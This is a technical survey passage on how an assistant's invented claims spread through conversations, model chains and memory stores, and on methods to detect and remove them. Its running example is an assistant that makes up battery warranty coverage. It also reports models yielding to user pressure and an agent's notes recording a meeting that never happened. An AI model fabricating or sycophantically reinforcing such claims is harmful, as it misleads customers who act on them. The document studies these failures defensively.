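A check also has to consider what the user can know. The customer knows when they bought the speaker but may be wrong about what the warranty covers. A reasonable rule would accept users' statements about their own circumstances, check their statements about the product against the sheet, and never accept a claim just because the assistant has already made it.

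Some statements fall between these cases. If the customer says someone in the shop promised that the warranty covers the battery, the checker can accept that the customer heard this, but not that it's true. The assistant could properly answer, "You say the shop promised this, but the sheet doesn't mention it."

### A store of accepted claims

VISTA, the method that Lewis and colleagues developed, keeps its own list of claims as the conversation goes on. It works in five steps:

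1. It starts with a store of background facts, such as the identity of a virtual museum guide. The store was empty in the team's experiments.
2. It splits the latest answer into claims, including presuppositions. It uses the earlier conversation to work out what words such as "it" refer to.
3. It compares each claim with the document for that turn and with the claims in the store, then marks it as verified or unverifiable.
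4. It sorts the unverifiable claims into four groups: contradicted, lacking evidence, abstention, and out of scope. Claims that are out of scope mostly concern opinions or personal experiences, such as a speaker's favourite painter.
5. It adds the verified and out-of-scope claims to the store, leaves out the others and moves on to the next answer.

Lewis and colleagues compared VISTA with FActScore and with a judge that gives each answer a single verdict. They used eight models as checkers on four benchmarks. These are GPT-5's results, as the percentage of answers that each method classified correctly:

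| Benchmark | VISTA | FActScore | Single verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIS | 60.2 | 59.2 | 57.4 |
| BEGIN | 87.2 | 71.0 | 70.0 |
| FaithDial | 79.5 | 67.0 | 64.7 |
| FADE | 63.4 | 59.9 | 59.5 |

VISTA scored higher than FActScore with all eight models on all four benchmarks, although its lead with GPT-5 on AIS is small enough to be due to chance. The single-verdict judge beat VISTA only with Llama 3.1 70B, by small margins on BEGIN and FaithDial.

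The store of accepted claims, which VISTA uses as evidence, doesn't explain these gains. With DeepSeek-V3 on FaithDial, VISTA's accuracy was 81.70% with the store and 81.74% without it. The conversation history was useful for understanding the claims, since removing it from the splitting step lowered accuracy to 77.24%. Removing the worked examples from all the prompts lowered it to 70.17%.

The store does help in some cases. In one conversation, a speaker says that people called Elvis Presley the king of rock and roll, and later compares him with Michael Jackson, the king of pop. The document for the later turn covers only Jackson, but VISTA can verify the claim about Elvis because it is in the store.

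A store of verified claims matters for systems that replace their passages at every turn. With a fixed grounding set, the checker can compare each claim with the original evidence again. A store would add no new evidence here, and any mistakes in it could lead the checker to accept later unsupported claims.

Contradictions are a better use for the store. Lewis and colleagues tested 500 conversations, half of which contained a reply that contradicted an earlier one. The table gives the percentage of contradictions that each method found:

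| Method | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard VISTA | 15.2 | 21.2 |
| VISTA with the full conversation | 86.4 | 61.2 |
| VISTA with the full conversation but no store | 85.6 | 33.6 |
| Single verdict | 86.8 | 52.0 |

Standard VISTA doesn't use the full conversation when it verifies claims, so it can miss conflicts that depend on context. "The assistant's brother lives out of town" and "the assistant's brother lives in the city" could both be true if there were two brothers, but the conversation makes clear there is only one. GPT-5 did almost as well without the store, while DeepSeek-V3 relied on it heavily.

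### One mistake that supports later claims

Suppose a checker wrongly accepts 10% of unsupported claims, and its errors are independent. If the assistant repeats its unsupported claim about the battery cover five times, the chance that the checker accepts it at least once is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. If the checker stores accepted claims as evidence, it will then accept later restatements of that claim and may also accept claims that depend on it, such as the one about the free replacement.

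The checker would wrongly accept an average of 0.5 of the five restatements without a store and 1.3 with one, because each mistake affects all the restatements that follow. These figures probably overstate the risk, since a model that rejects a claim once is likely to reject it again. If it always gave the same verdict on the same claim, the chance of accepting the battery cover claim at least once would stay at 10%. Different wordings could raise the risk towards the higher figure.

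VISTA also stores opinions and experiences, which are unverifiable by its own definition. Lewis and colleagues include them because a later answer might contradict them. For instance, a character who says Monet is her favourite painter shouldn't name Picasso two turns later.

But the verification step accepts any claim in the store as support, and an account of a personal experience can contain factual claims. Suppose the assistant says, "In my experience, this speaker is fine in the swimming pool." A checker could class this as a personal experience and store it. If the assistant later says that the speaker is suitable for swimming pools, the checker could accept the stored remark as support, even though the sheet lists the casing only as splash-resistant. The risk is greater with characters like Ruth, whose invented memories may all count as personal experience.

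A developer could avoid this by keeping one list of claims that the documents support, each with its supporting passage, and another list of everything the assistant has said. The checker would use the second list only to look for contradictions, not as evidence.

### Answers that agree with each other

*SKG-Eval* (Shil and Samui, 2026) describes a way to track a conversation without using a language model as the judge. A model turns each answer into short claims, such as "skipping breakfast, slows, metabolism", and a program links them in a graph that grows with each turn. The program then calculates how relevant each answer is to the question, how well the answer connects with earlier turns, and whether it contradicts them.

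The contradiction check looks for negations, opposites and conflicting numbers. It distinguishes properties that can have only one value, such as a person's date of birth, from those that can have several, such as a person's brothers. It also allows for legitimate corrections. When it finds a conflict, it can show which earlier statement the new answer contradicts. This could have caught the two different passengers in *Varghese*.

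The program compares new facts with earlier facts of the same kind, so it would probably miss the conflict among the *PICON* character's three answers about its marriage, which appears only when all three are taken together.

SKG-Eval also receives no source documents. It can use a reference answer, but only to judge relevance. It is designed to find contradictions, irrelevant answers, changes of topic and forgotten details, not unsupported claims. If the assistant repeats the claim about the battery cover consistently, there is no contradiction to find.

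The score for connecting with earlier turns could even favour claims built on invented ones. In Shil and Samui's example, the first answer says that skipping breakfast slows metabolism, and the third links a slow metabolism to weight gain. The third answer connects with the first whether or not the first is true. Similarly, the promise of a free replacement connects well with the earlier guess about the warranty.

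The score for the whole conversation gives recent turns more weight. This makes sense for detecting whether quality is falling, but several harmless answers at the end could raise the score even if an early false claim was never corrected.

### Wrong figures that become conclusions

A false claim may also become harder to recognise as later text builds on it. Singh and Pawar (2026) studied this in *The Hallucination Snowball*, using a chain of four models that write a financial report. A researcher extracts figures from company filings, an analyst calculates changes and ratios, a writer turns these into prose, and a reviewer checks the report for consistency. Each model after the first receives only the previous model's text, not the filings.

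In one example, a researcher reports Boeing's cost of goods sold as $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion. An analyst calculates an 8.3% increase from the wrong figure, and a writer attributes the increase to supply chain problems. A reviewer approves the report because its parts are consistent with each other. Anyone checking the report then has to question the explanation as well as the number.

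Singh and Pawar used 140 questions from FinanceBench, a set of questions about real company filings with known answers. They planted 346 wrong figures in the researcher's output, changing dollar amounts by 15–40% and percentages by 3–12 points. Two checkers then examined the text after each stage. GPT-4o had no documents and looked for suspicious figures, while a program compared the numbers with the correct ones. The table gives the percentage of planted errors that they found:

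| Text checked | GPT-4o without documents | Program with correct figures | Found by at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher's figures | 72.0 | 91.9 | 97.7 |
| Analyst's calculations | 60.4 | 73.1 | 84.4 |
| Writer's prose | 53.2 | 65.0 | 76.3 |
| Reviewed report | 50.9 | 67.1 | 76.3 |

GPT-4o had no documents to check against, so its fall from 72.0% to 50.9% measures how well a model can find errors without evidence, not how well a support checker works. It can detect an absurd profit margin, but costs that are wrong by 15% can still look plausible. The program's results also fell, so the lack of documents doesn't explain the whole decline.

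Both checkers missed 82 of the 346 errors (23.7%). Singh and Pawar conclude that these errors survived undetected, but some may have dropped out of the report, because the percentages cover all the planted figures, including any that the analyst or writer omitted. In a later experiment with Gemini 2.5 Flash in all four roles and no checks, only 60.7% of the planted figures seem to have reached the final report. An omitted figure can be harmless, or it can leave behind a false conclusion that is harder to trace.

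### Checks at each hand-over

In that later experiment, Singh and Pawar compared three versions of the chain: one without checks, one with a check on the final report, and one with a check at each hand-over. They don't explicitly define the "survival rate" they report, but it appears to be the share of planted figures still in the final report. It was 60.7% without checks, 58.4% with a check at the end and 16.2% with checks at each hand-over. The share of reports free of planted errors was 20.0% with the end check and 68.6% with the hand-over checks.

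Singh and Pawar argue that the timing of a check matters more than whether there is one. But their end check could only flag errors, while the checks at the hand-overs also passed corrections to the next model, so it is unsurprising that the end check hardly changed the final report. A fairer comparison would let the end check send the report back for correction. The hand-over checks were also given the correct figures, which an ordinary checker has to find in the documents.

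The program found more errors when it checked earlier: 75.4% at the first hand-over, 51.7% at the second and 10.7% at the third. Singh and Pawar infer that 89.3% of errors escape by the third check because the prose has made them nearly impossible to recover. However, the 10.7% appears to be a share of all 346 planted errors, and only 24.6% of the planted figures were still in the writer's text, so the third check found few errors partly because few were left.

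The checks at the hand-overs also left gaps. In about a third of the cases they caught, the wrong figure was removed but the next model didn't include the correct one. The version with these checks had an average quality score of 3.93 out of 5, compared with 4.44 for the version with a check at the end. But the judge looked only at internal consistency and had no access to the correct figures, so a fluent report built on a wrong figure could score higher than a correct one with a gap.

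Turns in a conversation differ from these hand-overs. The speaker's assistant can still read the product sheet at turn 6, whereas the writer in the chain never sees the filings. The original guess also stays in the conversation history word for word, so a checker can go back to it. An assistant answers a new question at every turn, while each model in the chain rewrites the same material. The rates from the financial reports therefore don't predict how quickly errors become hard to detect in a conversation.

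The reason to check early is different in a conversation, where the user reads every answer and can act on it right away. If a developer checks the speaker conversation only after turn 7, the customer may already have sent the speaker to the maker.

### A chain in which scores improved

Errors don't always grow as models build on each other's work. Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, ran 500 chains with GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3 70B on questions from ten fields. In chains of three models, the average hallucination score fell from 0.422 after the first answer to 0.272 after the last. They express the change as an amplification factor:

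amplification factor = final score / first score = 0.272 / 0.422 = 0.64

The score fell if the factor is below 1 and rose if it is above 1. Jamshidi and colleagues also measured factual accuracy, which fell slightly from 0.789 to 0.769. The later models may have removed some correct details along with the doubtful ones, which would lower both scores.

The set-up gave later models a better chance to correct mistakes than the financial reports did. Each model received the original question and all the earlier answers, and was asked to improve on them. Jamshidi and colleagues also tracked the models' own mistakes, whereas Singh and Pawar's main figures cover planted ones. The studies therefore don't contradict each other. Whether errors grow or shrink may depend on what the next model can see and what it is asked to do.

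The hallucination score combines a model's judgement with a measure of how similar each claim is to a list of reference facts, and is not a percentage of false claims. Similarity is a weak test of support, because a claim with one wrong detail can closely resemble the fact it misstates. "The two-year warranty covers the battery" is similar to "the warranty lasts two years from purchase", but doesn't follow from it.

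The score is also an average over the claims in each answer, so it can fall while the number of unsupported claims rises. For example, the first answer might make four claims, two of them unsupported. If the second answer repeats all four and adds four more, one of them unsupported, the unsupported share falls from 50% to 38% while the number of unsupported claims rises from two to three. The reported averages don't show how often this happened. To find out, researchers would have to follow each claim from answer to answer.

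### The first error and the errors that follow

In *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked models to separate an original error from the ones that follow from it. They took records of AI agents using tools, planted an error in one turn of each, and rewrote the later turns to fit. A model then had to decide whether the record contained an error, identify the earliest false turn as the root, and label the later errors as propagation.

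In one example, a user asks for a flight from London to Paris, but the agent searches for flights to Berlin. It then tells the user it found a flight to Paris for $280. The wrong destination in the search is the root error, and the false description of the flight follows from it. A check of the final answer alone would show that the search result doesn't support it, but not that the agent searched for the wrong city.

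Of the 14 models the researchers tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro was best at finding the root of an error in English (76%), and Qwen3-30B-A3B was best in Chinese (68%). These scores cover only records in which the model had correctly detected an error, so they overstate how often a model would find the root in practice. Qwen correctly judged whether a Chinese record contained an error only 46% of the time, which is below the 50% expected from a coin toss.

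Qiu and colleagues score only the root, not the labels for later errors. They also planted one error per record and told the models to name exactly one root, but a real conversation can contain several independent inventions. In the speaker conversation, the guess about the battery cover is a root, and the free replacement follows from it. The procedure at turn 3 is harder to label. It depends on the cover, but the cover doesn't imply that the customer has to post the speaker with a receipt, so the assistant made up that part separately.

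A more useful record would list the earlier claims that each new claim depends on. It would show that the promise of a free replacement depends on the length of the warranty, which the sheet supports, and on the claim that the warranty covers the battery, which the sheet doesn't support. If the assistant withdrew the claim about the battery, the developer could see that the assistant also had to withdraw the promise of a free replacement and the procedure for claiming it, but not the length of the warranty or the weight of the speaker.

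## Removing a false claim once it is in the conversation

Suppose the shop discovers after turn 7 that its assistant has been guessing about the battery. The simplest remedy is to tell the model to ignore what it said, but the guess stays in the conversation history, which the model receives again before every answer. Shnaidman (2026), in *Reset Is Not Recovery*, tested whether such instructions work and compared them with removing the text.

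The test uses multiple-choice questions, each with one wrong answer that Shnaidman chose in advance. A scripted user argues for that answer over several turns, going from a weak suggestion to strong insistence, and the model replies along the way. In one example, the model correctly answers that toads are frogs, then gives in when the user insists that they are different species. The user then asks the model to ignore this and answer from factual knowledge only, but the model repeats the wrong answer.

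Shnaidman measures what remains of the user's influence after each attempted repair:

gap = probability of the wrong answer after the repair − its probability when the model gets the question alone

The seven models come from the Qwen2.5, Mistral, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 families, have 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and all date from before 2025. Each answered 500 questions from TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, and 500 from MMLU-Pro, which has harder questions from many subjects. That makes 14 combinations of model and question set.

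| Repair | What happens to the false history | Combinations that recovered, out of 14 |
|---|---|---|
| The user asks the model to ignore the earlier pressure | Stays | 2 |
| The user admits that the claim was wrong | Stays | 2 |
| A system message warns about the pressure | Stays | 2 |
| The model checks its own answer | Stays | 3 |
| A neutral summary replaces the dialogue | Partly removed | 11 |
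| A factual restatement of the task replaces the dialogue | Partly removed | 12 |
| The developer cuts the turns with pressure | Removed | 14 |
| The developer starts a new conversation | Removed | 14 |

The standard for recovery is strict. Among other things, the gap can't exceed 2.5 percentage points and accuracy can't fall by more than one point. Qwen2.5-14B missed this standard on TruthfulQA with a gap of only 3.7 points after the request to ignore the pressure, but many other failures were large. Qwen2.5-1.5B gave the wrong TruthfulQA answer a probability of 17% when asked alone, 90% under pressure and 67% after the request. The average gap across all 14 combinations was 30 points.

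The perfect scores at the bottom of the table are unsurprising, because once the pressure is removed, the model receives almost the same text as when it gets the question alone. The summary and restatement results are more useful to a developer, because these methods usually worked while keeping part of the conversation.

### Partial removal and added evidence

Removing only the worst of the false history narrowed the gap much less. In five combinations with large gaps, the average gap was 46 points with the full history, 41 without the most insistent turn, and 28 with only the weakest pressure left. The gap fell to zero only when Shnaidman removed all of the false history. In the speaker conversation, deleting the guess at turn 2 would therefore probably not be enough, because turns 3, 4, 5 and 7 all repeat or rely on the claim that the warranty covers the battery.

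The effect might be smaller there, since the customer never argued for the battery cover. When the history contained the false answer but no user pushed for it, the gap was 5 to 17 points, compared with 30 under pressure. Neutral conversations of similar length produced no gap. But the histories with pressure also include the model's own answers, and Shnaidman didn't test these separately from the user's messages, so a model that repeats the wrong answer may be following the user or staying consistent with its earlier answers.

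Shnaidman also left the whole history in place and added a block of trusted evidence. Accuracy rose from 37% to 93%, and the share of questions on which the model chose the user's wrong answer fell from 41% to 4%. This was an ideal case, because Shnaidman built the evidence from the benchmark's reference material and correct answers. The speaker's product sheet can't help in the same way, because it was already in the input at every turn and has no information about what the warranty covers. The developer would have to add a sentence stating that this information is missing, which amounts to abstaining on the model's behalf. Shnaidman didn't test whether such a statement works as well as evidence that contains the answer.

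The evidence for similar remedies is weaker for pictures. The request to look again came with a new question, and CAVR, which reduces the weight of the conversation history in the computation, barely raised accuracy at turn 5.

### Reminders during the conversation

A developer could also repeat an instruction regularly, before a false claim has had much time to spread. Liu, Zheng and colleagues tried this in *Unsupported-Belief Reinforcement as a Reproducible Failure Boundary in Multi-Turn Conversational Systems*, a pilot study for a workshop at ICML 2026. They wrote nine synthetic users as stress tests and ran a 12-turn conversation with each user under each of three conditions, for 27 conversations in total. The conditions were periodic grounding prompts, a one-time instruction giving the assistant a safety-minded role, and no intervention. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2 scored how far the assistant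 endorsed unsupported beliefs, on a scale from −1 to 4.

Periodic grounding lowered the average score by 0.55 points compared with no intervention (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.73, p = 0.0078). The lowest p-value this test can give with nine users is 0.0039, so the difference was almost as consistent as such a small sample allows.

The regular prompts did no better than the one-time instruction. Their average scores differed by 0.03 points, with an interval from −0.20 to 0.18, so either could be slightly better. If the results hold up, the one-time instruction is the better choice because it requires fewer prompts.

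Nine synthetic users can't represent the range of real ones, and no people checked the scores. The researchers removed the prompts from the transcripts before scoring, but a separate test could still identify the condition from the assistant's wording 56% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. The judges may have picked up on the same differences in style. The abstract doesn't name the model that played the assistant. It also gives one score per conversation, so a lower score could mean that the assistant withdrew false claims or that it endorsed fewer in the first place. (ICML lists the same abstract under a second title, *A Prompt-Masked Pilot for History-Dependent Safety Degradation in Multi-Turn Conversational Agents*, but this is one study.)

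### Which claims fall with the first guess

To remove every trace of a false claim, a developer has to know which later claims depend on it. He, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Continuation*, keep a record of this while the conversation is going on. A language model, which they call the interpreter, labels each message with one or more of eight operations:

| Operation | What the speaker does |
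|---|---|
| Observe | States something as a fact |
| Hypothesize | Proposes an explanation or an option |
| Support | Gives evidence for a claim |
| Undermine | Gives evidence against a claim |
| Revise | Retracts or contradicts a claim |
| Expand awareness | Raises a possibility that nobody had considered |
| Resolve | Settles a claim or makes a decision |
| Question | Asks something |

An ordinary program, the symbolic engine, then updates a map of the conversation. For each claim, the map records which other claims it depends on and whether it is active, weakened, abandoned or resolved. The engine approves a new answer only if its claim, and every claim that one depends on, is active or resolved. When someone withdraws a claim, the engine follows the links backward to find every claim that depends on it.

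Suppose the shop applies this to the speaker conversation, adds the product sheet's facts to the map, records every link correctly, and then withdraws the guess from turn 2.

| Turn | Claim | Rests on | After the withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The battery lasts 12 hours | The sheet | Stands |
| 2 | The warranty lasts two years | The sheet | Stands |
| 2 | The warranty covers the battery | Nothing | Withdrawn |
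| 3 | The maker fits a new battery if the customer posts the speaker | The guess | Falls |
| 4 | A replacement after 20 months is free | The guess and the length of the warranty | Falls |
| 5 | The sheet contains the battery cover | The guess | Falls |
| 6 | The speaker weighs 540 grams | The sheet | Stands |
| 7 | The battery cover lasts two years | The guess and the length of the warranty | Falls |

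The three claims that stand are the ones the customer can still rely on.

The links also lead to claims that depend on the guess only indirectly. If the assistant had also said that the customer needn't save for repairs, that advice would depend on the free replacement, which depends on the guess. He and colleagues tested this on 64 scenarios in which a premise turns out to be wrong. Checking only for claims that depend directly on the premise found every affected claim in 13 scenarios, while following the whole chain did so in all 64. The researchers supplied the correct links, so this result shows only that the engine follows them correctly. GPT-4o, given the same short chains as text, also got all 64 right.

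The engine can't find the first guess by itself because it checks whether an answer fits what people have said in the conversation, not whether a document supports it. When the assistant states as a fact that the warranty covers the battery, the claim enters the map as an active observation with no support. The engine would then approve the free replacement. A separate check against the product sheet has to catch the guess before the map is useful.

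The map can also reject too much, because it treats every recorded support as necessary. Suppose the customer later found a page on which the maker promises free batteries. That page would be good support for the replacement by itself, but if the map still listed the guess as another support, withdrawing the guess would make the replacement fail the check.

### Results when facts change

He and colleagues tested whether the map helps models answer questions after facts have changed. In ReviseQA, a model receives a set of statements that is edited seven times, and after each edit it must say whether a conclusion still follows. In FactConsolidation, it receives a long list of facts, 35–40% of which later change, and must give the current values. The table shows the percentage of correct results for the strongest and weakest of the five models. The comparison method retrieves both old and new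 relevant statements together.

| Test | GPT-4o, retrieval | GPT-4o, map | Qwen2.5-7B, retrieval | Qwen2.5-7B, map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReviseQA, first two edits both right | 50.8 | 62.8 | 35.6 | 54.4 |
| ReviseQA, all seven edits right | 24.2 | 34.8 | 14.9 | 20.2 |
| FactConsolidation, one fact needed | 95.0 | 97.8 | 46.3 | 97.5 |
| FactConsolidation, several facts needed | 13.0 | 73.8 | 4.0 | 64.2 |

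Both models date from 2024. The largest gains came on questions that combine several facts, where one outdated fact is enough to make the answer wrong. On BEAM, a set of long everyday conversations, when someone had revised a relevant premise, the map scored 0.249 and retrieval scored 0.202. When every premise still held, the scores were nearly equal, at 0.347 for the map and 0.353 for retrieval.

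In all three tests, someone announces a change and the model has to stop using the old value. An invented claim about a fixed document is a harder case, because no new fact replaces it. The results therefore show what the map can do after someone withdraws a claim, but not how often anyone would notice that a claim needed to be withdrawn.

### When the interpreter gets it wrong

The engine's guarantees apply to the map, whose accuracy depends on the interpreter's labels. He and colleagues tested the labels on a 13-turn conversation they had written, in which three engineers look for the cause of a system failure. With full definitions and regular summaries of the map, Claude Sonnet 4 gave exactly the right set of labels for 63% of messages, GPT-4o for 52%, and two small models for about 30%. On the four turns that mattered most, such as the one where an engineer abandons a theory, Claude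 got the full set right only 30% of the time and GPT-4o 50%. Claude scored 0.83 out of 1 on those turns when partial matches counted, so many of its wrong sets were partly right.

Explicit changes were much easier. ReviseQA contains 4,361 edits that remove a premise the conclusion depends on, and GPT-4o recorded the removal in all but six. When GPT-4o had to extract every update from the text, accuracy on ReviseQA stayed within 2.3 points of the accuracy with ready-made updates.

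In ordinary conversation, people often change their position without announcing it. The system records an implicit change as a new observation and leaves the old one active. Suppose the assistant told the customer at turn 8 that a new battery costs £30, without saying that its earlier promise of a free replacement was wrong. The map would then contain both claims, and the engine would approve answers based on either.

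Turn 5 shows how a single label can defeat a retraction. The assistant says that, according to the sheet, the warranty covers the battery. If the interpreter links this claim to the guess, withdrawing the guess also removes the claim. But the sentence sounds like a report of a document, so the interpreter could reasonably record it as an observation that doesn't depend on any other claim. It would then remain after the guess was withdrawn, and the assistant could later use it to say again that the battery is covered. The interpreter could also wrongly link the length of the warranty to the guess because both appear in one sentence. Withdrawing the guess would then remove a fact that is on the sheet.

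### False claims in stored memory

Deleting a conversation doesn't remove a false claim that the assistant has saved elsewhere. Many assistants write information to a memory store and load it into later conversations. Claudius did this with its notes, which recorded a meeting that never took place. An assistant could therefore repeat the claim about the battery cover to a customer who returned a month later, with no record of how the claim arose.

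One safeguard is to test each fact before saving it. In *ConsistencyGate*, Zhang and Li (2026) ask a model five times to rate, from 0 to 1, how strongly the source text supports a proposed fact. The system saves the fact only if the average rating is at least 0.7.

They tested the gate on two sets of real conversations, for which they wrote equal numbers of true facts and false ones with a single detail changed. Without the gate, half of the saved test facts were false. With Qwen2.5-32B as the judge, the share fell to 34.1% in one set and 36.7% in the other. The published rates imply these counts:

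| Conversations | True facts saved | False facts saved |
|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo | 29 of 50 | 15 of 50 |
| Multi-Session Chat | 38 of 41 | 22 of 41 |

The gate rejected 42% of the true facts in the LoCoMo conversations, often because people had only implied them or spread the information over many turns. In the other set, it kept nearly all the true facts but let in more than half of the false ones. Llama-3.3-70B, a better judge, reduced the share of false facts to 19.0% and 32.1%. On short artificial texts with clear facts, Qwen's share was only 1.2%.

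The researchers also put the true facts into memory before the test, so the judge could often compare a false fact with the correct version. A live system usually doesn't have the correct version stored in advance.

### Five opinions from one model

Asking the model five times helps only if its mistakes vary. Suppose the model answers yes or no, wrongly accepts 20% of false claims, and a claim passes if it gets at least four yes votes out of five. If the mistakes are independent, a false claim passes 0.7% of the time (5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵). If the model instead accepts the same fifth of false claims every time, 20% still pass.

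The results look more like the second case. On the artificial texts, going from one vote to ten reduced the share of false facts from 6.9% to 5.6% with Qwen2.5-32B and made almost no difference with the other three models. Zhang and Li warn that a judge may consistently approve plausible but wrong claims when the source text doesn't contain enough to settle them. The claim that the warranty covers the battery is plausible in this way. A model that guesses at turn 2 that two-year warranties cover batteries may well make the same assumption when it judges the claim.

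The choice of source text matters even more than the number of votes. If the source is the conversation, which includes the assistant's statement that the warranty covers the battery, a judge that follows its instructions perfectly should rate the claim as fully supported. The shop would have to give the judge the product sheet instead.

### Quotes and trusted sources

In *Propose, Verify, Commit* (Lu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a model proposes a change to memory and has to quote the message the change comes from. A fixed program then compares the proposed value with that message and, if the change replaces an older fact, checks that the older fact exists. If the change passes, the system saves it with the speaker, the time and the original message. Old values stay in memory, marked as replaced.

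With Qwen3.7-Max, the system answered 68.2% of questions about long group conversations correctly, compared with 45.5% for the best alternative. Removing the evidence check lowered accuracy only to 65.9%, a difference of about 17 questions out of 745. Letting the model search its memory repeatedly made a larger difference, adding 7.9 points over a single round. The system correctly declined 79% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 84–96% for the five other memory systems, probably because its instructions favour continued searching over declining to answer.

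The program checks for overlapping words, which is a rough test. "The warranty does not cover the battery" shares nearly all its words with the opposite claim, while a correct update in different words may fail. The quote also shows only that someone wrote the sentence, so the assistant's own guess about the battery would pass.

To keep that guess out, the system has to take into account who made the claim. *LEDGER* (Islam, Shuvo and colleagues, 2026) ranks sources by trust. User messages, tool results and code changes rank highest, followed by documents and then the assistant's own statements, which can never create or change a stored fact. In tests with GPT-4.1 mini on simulated coding projects, the system correctly answered 62 of 67 questions about facts that an outdated document or the assistant had contradicted, compared with 31 when the model received the full history. The same team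 designed the test around this ranking, so the test shows that the rules work as intended but not that the ranking is right.

The ranking is partly wrong in the speaker example. A customer who writes "my battery is covered, so I'd like to claim" is repeating the assistant's guess, but the system would store the claim as coming from the most trusted kind of source, so the sheet couldn't override it. The shop should rank the sheet above the customer on the warranty, and the customer above every other source on the purchase date.

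Excluding the assistant's statements also makes it harder to answer questions about what the assistant said. On LongMemEval, a set of questions about long chat histories, the model answered only 3% of these questions with the fact store alone and 97% with the full history. Adding a search over the old messages brought the score back to 97%, but it also lets the model read claims the assistant made up.

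### What each method needs and loses

| Method | What it needs | Main cost | Useful context it can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to ignore a claim | Someone who notices the claim | One message | None, but the false claim stays too |
| Removing turns | A list of every turn that relies on the claim | Almost nothing to run | Anything else in those turns |
| Neutral summary | A summary that doesn't repeat the claim | An extra model call | Details that the summary omits |
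| Trusted evidence | A source that settles the question | Finding and checking the source | None |
| Dependency map | Correct labels and links, and a first withdrawal | A model reads and labels every message | Sound claims with a wrong link |
| Repeated support ratings | Source text for each fact | Five model calls per fact, about a third of a second | 7–42% of true facts in the tests on real conversations |
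| Quote check | The original message | Several model calls to save and to search | Correct updates in different words |
| Ranking of sources | A ranking that matches their reliability | One model call per session and one per question | What the assistant said |

Whether a dependency map saves tokens depends on how often people use it. On FactConsolidation, GPT-4o processed roughly 16 times as many tokens as the text contained to build the map. Each later question then needed fewer than 200 tokens, so after about 16 questions the map had used no more tokens in total than sending the whole text each time. A support chat of seven turns would rarely include that many questions. For a short conversation about a short document, it is simpler to check every answer against the document. This also catches the first guess before anything depends on it, much as the checks at each hand-over did in the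 financial reports.

If the shop finds the guess late, it can rewrite the assistant's earlier turns. It could replace the guess at turn 2 with a statement that the sheet doesn't say what the warranty covers, correct the four later claims that depend on the guess, and keep everything else. Shnaidman's results suggest that rewriting the turns would work better than an instruction, although none of the repairs in that study edited individual claims.

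Rewriting the history changes only what the model receives. The customer still remembers the promise of a free battery, and if they mention it, an assistant with a rewritten history may deny making it. The shop also has to tell the customer which answers were wrong and keep that correction in the history, even though the correction mentions the false claim again.
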